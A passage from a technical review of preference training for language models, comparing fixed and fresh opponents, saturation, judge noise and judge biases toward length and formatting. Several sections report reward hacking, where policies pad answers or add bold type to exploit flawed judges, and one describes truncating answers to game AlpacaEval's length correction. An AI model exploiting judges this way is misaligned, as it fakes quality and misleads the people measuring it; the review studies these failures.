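| β = 0.125 | 76.7% (69–83%) | 83.7% | 83.5% (74–90%) | 92.1% |

With the outside judge, a single scale of model strength nearly accounts for the results. The prediction for the RLHF model is within a point of its actual win rate, and over all twelve comparisons the other models beat BR by an average of only 2.5 points more than predicted. BR's heavy defeats therefore need no special explanation, because models with win rates near 100% can still differ greatly in strength. Measured in log odds, BR improved roughly 60% as much as the RLHF model. On this reading, BR's gain was real but looked larger than it was because the opponent was weak.

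However, the ranges are wide enough that there could still be a modest opponent-specific gain. The formula also doesn't measure any gain that all the models share, and none of the comparisons includes a strong outside model that would show one.

### Room for a specific effect

The training judge's figures fit the predictions less well. All twelve models beat BR more often than predicted, by 12 points on average, and the self-play result is well outside its range. Reversing the calculation gives a rough size for the possible effect. BR should beat the SFT model 89% of the time based on its losses to the RLHF model, or 82% based on its losses to the self-play model. It wins 93.3% of the time, so about 5 to 11 points of that win rate might be specific to the SFT model.

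But the formula also fails badly for pairs that do not include BR, the model that trained only against the fixed SFT policy, so whatever causes the errors isn't confined to that model. The formula predicts that self-play will beat the β = 0.75 model 64% of the time, but the observed figure is 82%. It also predicts that one of the models that trained against an average of its own past versions will beat the RLHF model 41% of the time, but the observed figure is 64%.

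A little noise in the judge could cause these discrepancies. Suppose the training judge's verdict is random on 3% of pairs. No model could then win more than 98.5% of the time, and a model at 98% would be much further ahead of one at 93% than the raw odds imply. With this correction, the predicted win rates over BR become 83.4% for the RLHF model and 91.9% for self-play, almost exactly the observed 83.3% and 91.8%. The 3% is a guess chosen because it fits, and the β = 0.125 model's 98.6% is slightly above the implied ceiling, though within sampling error. Still, the calculation shows that a judging error too small to notice in any other way can produce a 13-point gap.

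These figures are probably plain win rates, which is how the predictions above treat them, although Munos and colleagues label them as the regularised preference, which would include the KL penalty. That label can't be right if the penalty covers whole summaries, as their definition has it. The highest penalised score that any policy can reach against its own reference is τ·log Z, the quantity derived for the exact solution. It is largest when the win rates of the reference's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then it is about 1 + τ·log τ, or 96.1% at τ = 0.008. Twelve of the thirteen trained models score higher than that against the SFT model.

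### Slower learning

Saturation could have produced BR's results without any overfitting. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small improvement in score raises the win rate in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current win rate. This factor is 0.25 against an equal opponent and about 0.065 against one that loses 93% of the time, so the same improvement raises the win rate about a quarter as much against the weaker opponent. A self-play opponent improves along with the policy, so the factor stays at 0.25.

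The shared settings probably made this worse. Munos and colleagues tried four values of τ between 0.005 and 0.02, then used 0.008 for every run of this kind. To give BR the same balance between reward and penalty as self-play, τ would have had to fall to about 0.002 by the end, below any value they tried. Subtracting 1/2 in the update also suits self-play better. Munos and colleagues do this to reduce noise, and in self-play 1/2 is exactly the average win rate. Once BR wins 93% of the time, nearly every update contains an extra 0.43 that is unrelated to which summary is better. This cancels out over many samples, but it adds noise just when the useful differences have become small.

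Two further runs support the same conclusion. Their opponents' weights were running averages of the policy's past weights, over roughly the last 1,000 steps in one run and 2,000 in the other. According to the outside judge, the first model beat the RLHF model 46.8% of the time and the second only 32.0%. By the end of training, the SFT model's weights made up less than 1% of either average, so its peculiarities should have largely gone from both opponents. An opponent that merely lagged behind the policy was apparently still enough to hold it back.

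Munos and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise each method's settings, used the same settings for all the methods based on the preference model, and did not set out to show that any method was superior.

### What separate tuning changed

Some of the same researchers soon ran a more careful comparison in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They used policies and preference models of the same sizes, with PaLM 2 again as the outside judge. They chose the penalty and stopping point separately for each method, trained for up to 30,000 steps, and repeated each final run with three random seeds.

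The later study's best mixed-opponent model used β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, as in the earlier study, and the score-trained model again used τ = 0.05. The mixed-opponent model now won 72.9% of comparisons with the score-trained model, up from 59.8%. Since those settings had not changed, the improvement probably came from the learning rate, the length of training or the choice of stopping point. It amounts to about 0.6 in log odds, whereas BR trailed the RLHF model by 1.75. An equal improvement would raise BR's win rate against the RLHF model from 14.8% to about 24%. Tuning might well help BR more than that, since the shared settings seem to have suited it badly, but these results don't show how much more.

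The original study's margins of error cover the sampling of summaries but not chance variation between training runs, so a single unlucky run might have caused BR's losses. When Calandriello and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds, they found standard deviations of at most 4.1 points, and variation of that size would not explain the losses.

They also prove that when training with a mixed opponent has fully settled, the opponent is the Nash equilibrium of a game with a heavier KL penalty, τ/(1 − β) instead of τ. At β = 0.75, the penalty would rise only from 0.008 to 0.032. With a penalty that light, the opponent should still be far better than the SFT model, and a policy trained against it should end up close to the self-play policy. In Munos and colleagues' β sweep, however, the β = 0.75 model beat the RLHF model only 28.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for self-play.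 The most likely reason is that 10,000 steps were too few for it to settle. If so, the same was probably true of BR.

Calandriello and colleagues chose each model's stopping point by how often it beat one fixed score-trained model, which therefore served as a kind of opponent. It was far more informative than the SFT model. The five other methods beat it between 73% and 79% of the time, and those win rates predict all ten direct comparisons among the five to within about four points. We would expect this if the earlier study's predictions were poor because its win rates were saturated.

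The test set may help explain the saturation. The evaluation prompts came from XSum, a collection of news articles, and Calandriello and colleagues say that the earlier study followed the same procedure. The SFT model had learned to summarise Reddit posts, so some of its weakness may have been unfamiliarity with news, which any further training on news articles would tend to correct.

The comparison has one large gap for this question. Calandriello and colleagues tried only β = 0.125 and β = 0.25 for the mixed opponents in the main comparison, so it has no separately tuned counterpart to BR.

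### Later experiments without the fixed opponent

Later studies of these methods still compare fresh opponents with one another. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a general-purpose Google model, with three methods that all draw both answers from the current policy. The outside judge was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

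The three models beat their SFT model 93.3%, 93.6% and 94.3% of the time. The best of them has the same 94.3% win rate as the worst of the trained models in Munos and colleagues' study. The direct comparisons were close, with the winners preferred 52.8%, 53.4% and 56.3% of the time. Predictions based on the SFT win rates get the winner wrong in one of the three pairs. They put Online DPO at 48.4% against Online IPO, but it won 52.8% of the time, and the difference is slightly larger than sampling error would normally produce. Even with opponents that improve along with the policy, small differences in win rate against the reference are a poor guide to which model is better.

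Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) address the worry about overfitting more directly in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*. They argue that training against one opponent at a time leads to unstable behaviour and narrow exploration, and they propose training against a population that can include the policy's earlier versions. But this criticism applies to self-play as much as to training against a fixed SFT model. If training against a population works better than training against a single moving opponent, that does not show how much harm a single fixed opponent does.

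*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) describes a rough parallel, in which a language-model agent trained on games against a random player, against search programs of increasing strength, and against itself. Self-play gave the largest average improvement against four test opponents. When one side was much stronger, it kept winning with the same few strategies, so the games had less variety to learn from. This loss of variety resembles saturation more than overfitting, but the random player was barely weaker than the agent, which beat it only 57% of the time before training.

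None of these results replaces a second, properly tuned run against the fixed SFT model, and BR still seems to be the main direct evidence of its kind. Such a run should need less compute than the mixed-opponent method, which Tiapkin and colleagues left out because they estimated that each configuration would take about a thousand GPU-hours, mainly because sampling from the mixture is slow. A run at β = 1 needs no mixture, and the developer can generate the SFT model's summaries in advance. With a lower τ and more steps, it could show whether overfitting or slow learning better explains BR's results. Overfitting would be the better explanation if BR came to beat the SFT model 99% of the time but still lost most of its comparisons with self-play. If BR instead caught up with the others, the original problem was slow learning.

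## Experiments that change the quality or freshness of the reference answers

Munos and colleagues varied the opponent by mixing the current policy into it. Others have changed the reference answers, either by taking better ones from other models or by replacing old ones as training goes on. Most of these experiments involve open-ended writing and conversation, which have no answer key, so the reward has to come from a comparison or a learned score.

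### Four sets of stored answers

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write long texts, starting from a version that had already had supervised fine-tuning on writing tasks. Each prompt has a stored reference answer, and a judge (the Alibaba model Qwen-Plus) compares the policy's answer with it. The reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so the average reward is the win rate over the stored answers. The judge always sees the policy's answer second. This deliberately puts the policy at a disadvantage, because model judges tend to favour the answer they see first, and it halves the number of judge calls compared with running each comparison in both orders.

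In one experiment, Lei and colleagues gave each prompt a single reference for the whole run and varied its source. They measured the results on WritingBench, which scores each text on its own and uses a different judge.

| Source of the reference answers | Score after training | Change from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (SFT model) | 83.71 | |
| The SFT model itself | 86.80 | +3.09 |
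| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 | −1.20 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that self-generated references saturate quickly, with progress stopping once the policy wins easily, and that the best references make training unstable by giving too few rewards early on. The scores support the second claim much better than the first. The run against the best answers finished below its starting point. The run against the SFT model's own answers achieved 94% of the gain of the most successful run, and the 0.18-point gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.23 between repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus run. Its reward may well have saturated, but this had little effect on its final score.

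However, the Qwen-Plus answers may not have been a stronger opponent. Qwen-Plus scores 77.62 on WritingBench, six points below the SFT model. But the training prompts were atypical, because Lei and colleagues had selected those on which the best answer from another model beat the SFT model's by the widest margin. The SFT model's own answers to these prompts averaged 78.84, compared with 84.20 before selection, and the best competing answers were about nine points better. So the opponent in the last row of the table is clearly much stronger, but the opponents in the second and third rows may be similar in quality.

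It is not obvious why a strong reference should do more damage than a weak one. A win-or-loss reward carries equally little information whether the policy wins or loses 95% of the time. The judge's errors also matter equally in both cases. If the policy's answer is better 5% of the time and the judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong, the policy wins 14% of its comparisons. About two-thirds of those wins are judging errors, so training mostly reinforces answers that should have lost. If the policy's answer is instead better 95% of the time, about two-thirds of its losses are judging errors.

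The difference is probably in when the comparison becomes uninformative. A policy that trains against its own old answers starts roughly even with them and reaches the uninformative stage only after it has learned and improved, whereas a policy that trains against much better answers starts in that stage and may never leave it. This would also explain why a weak opponent did so little harm here, in a run of about 400 steps. A longer run would have a larger share of its steps in the uninformative stage.

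Lei and colleagues report benchmark scores for the four models, but not how often each one beat its own reference set or the other three sets, so the table can't show how much of each win rate was specific to the reference. If the model trained on self-generated references beat those references 95% of the time but did no better than the others against DeepSeek-R1's answers, that would point to saturation or an opponent-specific gain. The gain did carry over to the benchmark, where a judge not used in training scored the texts without seeing the reference.

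### A harder reference after every win

Lei and colleagues' remedy is to start with an easy reference for each prompt and replace it when the policy wins. Their schedule works as follows:

1. Before training, the initial policy and four other models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) answer every prompt. A grading model scores the five answers and ranks them from worst to best.
2. Each prompt starts with its worst answer as the reference, which is usually about as good as what the policy can already write.
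3. When a prompt comes up in training, the policy writes an answer and the judge compares it with the current reference.
4. After a win, the next answer in the ranking becomes the reference for that prompt. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays the same. A prompt that has reached its best answer keeps it.

The reference answer for each prompt therefore improves at its own pace. If the stored answer to the wasp question were a refusal, the policy could be rewarded for beating it only once. The next time, a one-line answer would be compared with a better reference answer. This addresses both opponent-specific gains and saturation, because it removes a fault from the reference as soon as the policy has shown that it can avoid that fault.

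One win is weak evidence of that, though. A policy that beats a reference only 20% of the time has a 59% chance of winning at least once in four attempts, and the schedule never moves a prompt back to an easier reference. If the run used all 3,000 selected prompts, 400 steps of 32 prompts each would reach each prompt only about four times, so the policy would face the best reference only on prompts where it had won almost every time.

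Averaged over three writing benchmarks, the SFT model scored 82.17. Training with references of mixed quality in no particular order raised the score to 83.41. A fixed progression from easier to harder material raised it to 83.83, and the adaptive schedule raised it to 84.49. The adaptive schedule beat the fixed progression by 0.66 points, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.54, so the ranking is plausible but uncertain. When Lei and colleagues replaced the training judge, Qwen-Plus, with DeepSeek-V3, the adaptive schedule scored 84.30, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on using Qwen-Plus as the judge.

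On WritingBench, the adaptive schedule scored 87.23, only 0.43 points more than the run that used only the SFT model's own answers as references. The two runs may not have used the same prompts, because the comparison of reference sets apparently drew on only one of the two training collections. Even so, a fixed weak reference seems to have produced most of the improvement that the adaptive schedule did.

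### A good reference delays exploitation

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, tested whether a reference answer could protect training from a flawed judge. They were building an empathetic companion chatbot from Qwen3-32B. One of their judges was WorldPM-72B, a reward model that gives each answer a single score. After they fine-tuned it on their own preference data, it picked the preferred answer in 98% of test pairs. But the preferred answers in that data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length.

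In one run, the reward was WorldPM's score for the policy's answer. After about 3,000 samples, the reward rose sharply and answers became much longer. Zhang and colleagues identify this as reward hacking, meaning the policy was exploiting WorldPM instead of improving. In a second run, the reward was WorldPM's estimated probability that the policy's answer was better than a fixed, high-quality reference. The same thing happened after about 4,000 samples, though the reward rose more smoothly.

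To remove the incentive to pad answers, the developer probably has to change the judge, not the reference. If WorldPM calculates the probability from the difference between the two scores, as single-score models normally do, subtracting the reference's score does not change which of two answers gets the higher reward. A padded answer that outscores a concise one still has the better chance of beating the reference, however good the reference is. Converting the difference to a probability only reduces the reward for beating the reference by a wide margin.

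Zhang and colleagues did that too, training a language model to reason about the conversation before choosing between the policy's answer and the reference. They saw no sudden jump in reward when they trained the policy with this new empathy judge. But that run also included a second judge, which rewarded answers for sounding human, so it does not isolate the new judge's effect. The onset figures of 3,000 and 4,000 samples come from training curves, and they report no repeated runs, so the delay of 1,000 samples could partly be chance.

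Zhang and colleagues deliberately used mediocre references for the final chatbot. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write and grade candidate answers, and kept those graded three out of five. They also discarded prompts on which the starting policy already beat the reference consistently. Like Lei and colleagues' result for the best references, these choices suggest that a useful reference is one the policy can beat some of the time.

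### Frozen and refitted comparisons

A reference can also go out of date without appearing in any comparison. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a small classifier to distinguish expert answers from the policy's. The policy's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an expert wrote it. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 expert answers, half for adults and half for children.

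The classifier uses only eight features of an answer: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another model, five numbers describing the topic, and the length. It is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products, so a developer can tell from its coefficients what it rewards. If the developer fits it only once, against samples from the initial policy, it will keep rewarding whatever set the experts apart from that policy, even after the difference has gone. This is much the same weakness that a fixed opponent has. The developer can instead refit the classifier during training against the policy's recent answers. In the runs with refitting, the original samples and the recent ones had equal total weight.

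Wiliński and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, after supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers. The frozen classifier had positive coefficients for length and its square, so it tended to score longer answers as more expert, even when they were longer than the experts' own. The expert answers averaged 532 tokens, but training against the frozen classifier raised the policy's average from 574 tokens to 1,480. By the end, the classifier scored a randomly chosen expert answer above a randomly chosen policy answer only 7.6% of the time.

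Under the refitted classifier, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. As the policy's answers grew longer, length stopped being a sign of an expert answer, and the refitted classifier no longer rewarded it in the same way. The classifier could then barely distinguish the policy's answers from the experts', and was right in 54% of pairs.

An outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the resulting models with the original Instruct model. It judged each pair of answers in both orders. The win rates below exclude pairs where its verdict changed with the order, whereas win rates elsewhere usually count ties as half a win.

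| Starting point | Features | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| SFT model | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Instruct model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| SFT model | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The runs that reached 58.1% and 85.8% started from the same SFT model and used all eight features. The SFT model itself had a win rate of 79.0% over the Instruct model. Training against the frozen classifier lowered that rate by about 21 points, while training with refitting raised it by about seven. If the models' quality can be measured on a single scale, these figures imply that the frozen-classifier model would win only 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, while the refitted one would win 62%.

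Most of the gap depends on the length feature. Without it, the frozen and refitted runs from the SFT model are less than a point apart, well within sampling error. For the runs from the Instruct model, removing length helped by 16 points and refitting by five. An out-of-date comparison seems to have done serious damage only when it gave the policy something easy to exploit. The intervals Wiliński and colleagues report account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

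The frozen run's loss came from a flaw in the judge, but the initial policy helped create that flaw. A classifier trained on comparisons with one policy can learn to treat that policy's peculiarities as signs of low quality. The three explanations for a high win rate are therefore harder to separate here than when the judge is independent of the opponent. This experiment comes closest of the group to identifying what the policy exploited, because Wiliński and colleagues could inspect the coefficients and then remove the feature. They did not look for faults outside the eight features, such as refusals or an odd style, which the classifier could detect only indirectly.

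### Opponents from the current policy

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the freshest possible references, which are answers the policy has just written. The method samples a group of answers to each prompt from the policy, picks one at random as a temporary reference, and compares the others with it. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge scores it higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. As in self-play, the reference improves along with the policy, so the policy can't saturate the reward by improving.

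A randomly chosen reference may still be unusually good or bad. Jia and colleagues worry that the policy could then overfit to superficial patterns in that one answer, which would be a small version of the problem with a fixed opponent. They therefore skip a prompt when the verdicts are too lopsided, which in a group of 16 means that 13 or more verdicts agree.

They had first considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference. They rejected this because the policy soon outgrows such an answer and learns less from beating it, but they give no figures for the comparison. The results they do report change the judge as well as the opponent. Starting from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without supervised fine-tuning, they compared their method with ordinary training on a single-score reward model:

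| Model | Score on their own test set | Average length | Average length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | | |
| Single-score reward | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Fresh opponents, pairwise judge | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The last column measures passages in which the model explains how well its text meets the request. Both kinds of padding fell sharply, but the better judge could have caused this without the fresh opponents. Jia and colleagues also note that the single-score model's answers had sometimes become unreadable, yet that model scored higher on WritingBench, 8.87 compared with 8.29. The WritingBench scores in Lei and colleagues' experiments should therefore be treated with caution. However, Lei and colleagues also had people compare the trained models with the strongest SFT models, and the trained models won more often.

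Jia and colleagues trained a second model from an SFT model with the same method, and human ratings show a more modest gain. In 166 comparisons with the SFT model, it won 47, tied 106 and lost 13. Its win rate was 60% with ties counted as half a win, or 78% with ties excluded.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the policy's own answers in a knockout tournament. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes eight reports on the same research question. In the simplest version, a judge compares the reports in pairs, and each winner earns a point and advances, until one is left. The winner finishes with three points, the runner-up two, the two losing semi-finalists one each, and the other four none. Repeating the tournament with new pairings separates the reports more finely. The totals, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, become the rewards.

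Yang and colleagues tried ten versions of the tournament on a benchmark of research reports. Their scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09, with no clear pattern as the number of repeats increased. A method that scores each report separately got 50.71, and one that compares every pair of reports got 50.57. Yang and colleagues describe their best version as 4.52 points above the strongest alternative, but that is its lead over the pairwise method, which had the lower score of the two. Four of the ten versions scored below 50.71, and the average was 51.8. Choosing the best of ten on the same benchmark probably accounts for much of the reported lead.

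Yang and colleagues point out that when opponents are fresh, the trend in reward can't show whether the policy has improved, because the reward compares each answer with others from the same policy. A developer can monitor progress against a fixed reference, even a poor one, while training against something else, though the policy's win rate against that reference will become uninformative near 100%.

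Drawing opponents from the current policy removes the reward for avoiding a fault that only the old model had, but the policy can still gain by exploiting flaws in the judge. If the judge scores padded reports higher, the longest of eight reports will tend to win, and training will make the next eight longer.

### An argument for saturation

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) disputes the assumption behind all these remedies, that a nearly perfect win rate is a problem. It argues that saturation is useful because it stops over-optimisation on prompts the policy has already won. If the judge is imperfect, further increases in score on such a prompt are increasingly likely to come from exploiting the judge's errors. A reward based on the probability of winning weakens the incentive to keep raising that score, so the policy has more to gain on the prompts it still loses.

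Zhang and colleagues' result gives this some support, since a reward that could not exceed 1 delayed exploitation. Lei and colleagues' experiment also gives it some support, since self-generated references did little harm. But the delay was short, and an upper limit on the reward didn't prevent the exploitation that Wiliński and colleagues found. Their reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't rise above zero, yet the policy's answers still nearly tripled in length.

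The training algorithm may be part of the reason. GRPO, which Wiliński and colleagues used, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and, in its standard form, divides by their standard deviation. If half the answers have a 97% chance of beating the reference and half have a 99% chance, the rescaled rewards are −1 and 1, the same as for chances of 30% and 70%, so the rescaling cancels the saturation on that prompt. If the reward is only a win or a loss and every answer wins, there are no differences to rescale, and the rewards for that prompt don't change the model. Zhang and colleagues found that win-or-loss rewards delayed exploitation longer than probabilities did, which fits this explanation, although they attribute the delay to the clearer signal from a simple verdict.

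Even where saturation works as intended, its value depends on how good an answer must be to beat the reference. If the reference is a sound answer, a policy that beats it 95% of the time may have little left to learn about that prompt, and further training would mainly test the judge's weaknesses. But if the reference is a refusal, "Buy a can of wasp spray and follow the label" wins just as reliably, and saturation would end training on that prompt before the policy had any incentive to mention the ladder.

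## Evidence on length and style: how much of a win over the reference they explain

A program can count words and bullet points, so length and formatting are the easiest parts of a win to measure. In early experiments with open models, longer answers accounted for about half to nearly all of the gain in learned score over the SFT model. But length alone did not reliably win comparisons, and the newest judges seem to penalize obvious padding.

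In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from the Stack Exchange sites and uses upvotes to decide which is better. RLCD pairs chat replies from a language model that was prompted once for a good reply and once for a bad one. For each set, the researchers fitted a reward model and then trained the policy to score higher on it on average, with a KL penalty. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models then compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts.

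### Comparing answers of similar length

Training made the answers longer in all three settings. To see how much of the gain in reward came from this, Singhal and colleagues sorted both models' answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the trained model's, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result is the gain in reward when answers of similar length are compared.

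Suppose the SFT model's short answers score 0.20 and its long ones 0.90, while the trained model's score 0.25 and 0.95. If the SFT model writes short answers 90% of the time and the trained model writes long ones 90% of the time, the average reward rises by 0.61. Only 0.05 of that, about 8%, is improvement at a given length.

| Data | SFT length (tokens) | Length after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Same share with a heavier KL penalty |
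|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is the least reliable of these figures, because the trained model's answers were so much longer than the SFT model's that few buckets contained both. The heavier penalty kept the two models' answers closer in length, so 15.1% is probably a better guide. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so training could gain less by lengthening them.

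The rest of the gain includes some useful content. For example, a warning about the ladder makes the answer about the wasps' nest longer, and the bucket method attributes the warning's value to length. The method also divides up the gain in the reward model's score rather than the gain in win rate.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

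reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried drawing eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest, which requires no training. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
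| Ordinary training on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did as well as the learned reward, within sampling error. A developer could not tell from these win rates alone which model had learned from human judgments and which from a word count.

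Choosing the longest answer (bottom row) gave a clear advantage only on Stack. On WebGPT and RLCD, it produced longer answers than the length-only model, but its win rates were 8 and 12 points lower. So the judges were not simply picking the longer text, and training on length must have changed something else about the answers.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive, rambling text is unlikely under the SFT model, so the penalty pushes the policy to fill the extra space with more descriptive writing. In the RLCD results, removing the penalty cut the win rate from 64% to 51%, which fits this explanation. The formula may also have helped, because it gives less reward to answers beyond the target length. Choosing the longest of eight answers sets no such limit, and will often select one in which the SFT model rambled.

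Much of the extra length on WebGPT didn't help. The ordinary model wrote nearly twice as much as the length-only model but did only two points better. In another run, Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward during training, and the resulting model averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. The reward model scored it much lower, but it still won 49% of its comparisons with the ordinary model.

This points to a flaw in the reward model. People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and were confident mainly where length predicted which answer was preferred.

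The SFT model did not cause that flaw. The reward models learned from existing comparison datasets, and the policy trained on their scores, not on wins over the SFT model. The SFT model was the anchor for the KL penalty and became the opponent only in the evaluation. These experiments therefore show that a developer can easily beat a terse reference, but not that training against one makes a model verbose. The simulated judges may also favour length, as Singhal and colleagues warn, although the results for the longest of eight suggest that this preference was not very strong.

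### Bold type and bullet points

Formatting can win comparisons without adding any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed one feature at a time from answers that contained it and asked judges to compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. It also preferred versions with emojis, links and exclamation marks. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, the answers voters preferred also contained more bold type and lists, but the difference was smaller than in GPT-4's verdicts.

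A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with at most 71,600 comparisons and removed every answer with bold type or lists. A reward model trained on the rest preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it was 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs that favored bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

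They used a reward model with both biases to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used a lot of formatting. Going from one answer to the best of 256 raised the share with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a much larger effect on a plainer SFT model built on Llama-3-8B:

| Training method | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
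|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers. In the offline version, the SFT model wrote all the answers before training began. In the iterative version, the current policy wrote new answers in each of three rounds, and the reference policy changed each round. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Singhal and colleagues used, also learns from the current policy's answers.

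The methods that trained on answers drawn from the current policy came to use far more bold type than the one that trained on stored answers, so drawing fresh answers did not protect training from the reward model's bias.

### When both models have the same style

An advantage from style can still be specific to one opponent. Suppose a model gives the same answers as a plain SFT model but adds bold type, and the judge shares GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold type. The new model beats the SFT model 89.5% of the time, but it wins only 50% of the time against a model that gives equally good answers and already uses bold type. The formatting still matters against this second opponent, because without it the new model would win only 10.5% of the time.

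This gain, like the gain from padding answers against a two-line reference, depends on both a flaw in the judge and the opponent's style, so changing either would remove it.

Style can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a second model uses the same bold type but also gives better answers, and wins 70% of comparisons when both sides have the same formatting. If the judge's preference for bold type adds a fixed bonus to the score, this model beats the SFT model 95% of the time. The two new models' win rates then differ by less than six points against the SFT model, but by 20 points against an opponent that uses bold type.

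*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows that style can change a model's win rate substantially without any training. The researchers gave a version of GPT-4 Turbo three different instructions and had another GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those it gave under the standard instruction. The model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

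So if the concise version had been the reference, the same model under its standard instruction would have had a 77.1% win rate. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since the shortest possible answer can leave out something useful. But a developer would normally take a 77% win rate over an SFT model as evidence of successful training.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction, which AlpacaEval now reports. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the log odds that model m beats baseline b on prompt x are

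(θₘ − θ_b) + φ·tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ

The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term allows some prompts to be harder for one model than for the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and average the predicted win probability across prompts.

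The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The standard version's win rate over the concise one fell from 77.1% to 58.1%, which removes nearly three-quarters of its lead in log odds. The correction also changed how models ranked. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model with preference training, originally beat the baseline 33.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus, and its answers were about 80% longer than Claude's. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 29.7%. Dubois and colleagues found that open models with preference training fell furthest in the ranking, which suggests that training had taught many of them to exploit the judge's preference for length.

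Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may like long answers too.

Length control has two drawbacks when the reference is terse. It estimates how the trained model would do if its answers were as short as the reference's. If the reference is an SFT model that answers in two lines, the regression has to extrapolate to two-line answers the trained model may never write. Length control can also remove credit for useful content. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which matches the length of the reference answer to that of the tested model's answer. The researchers who proposed it argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. AdapAlpaca seems fairer when the reference is a terse SFT model, because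 it gives the reference enough space to include the ladder too.

A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the regression, the short length then accounted for the losses, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. The final version includes a penalty on the size of φ, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

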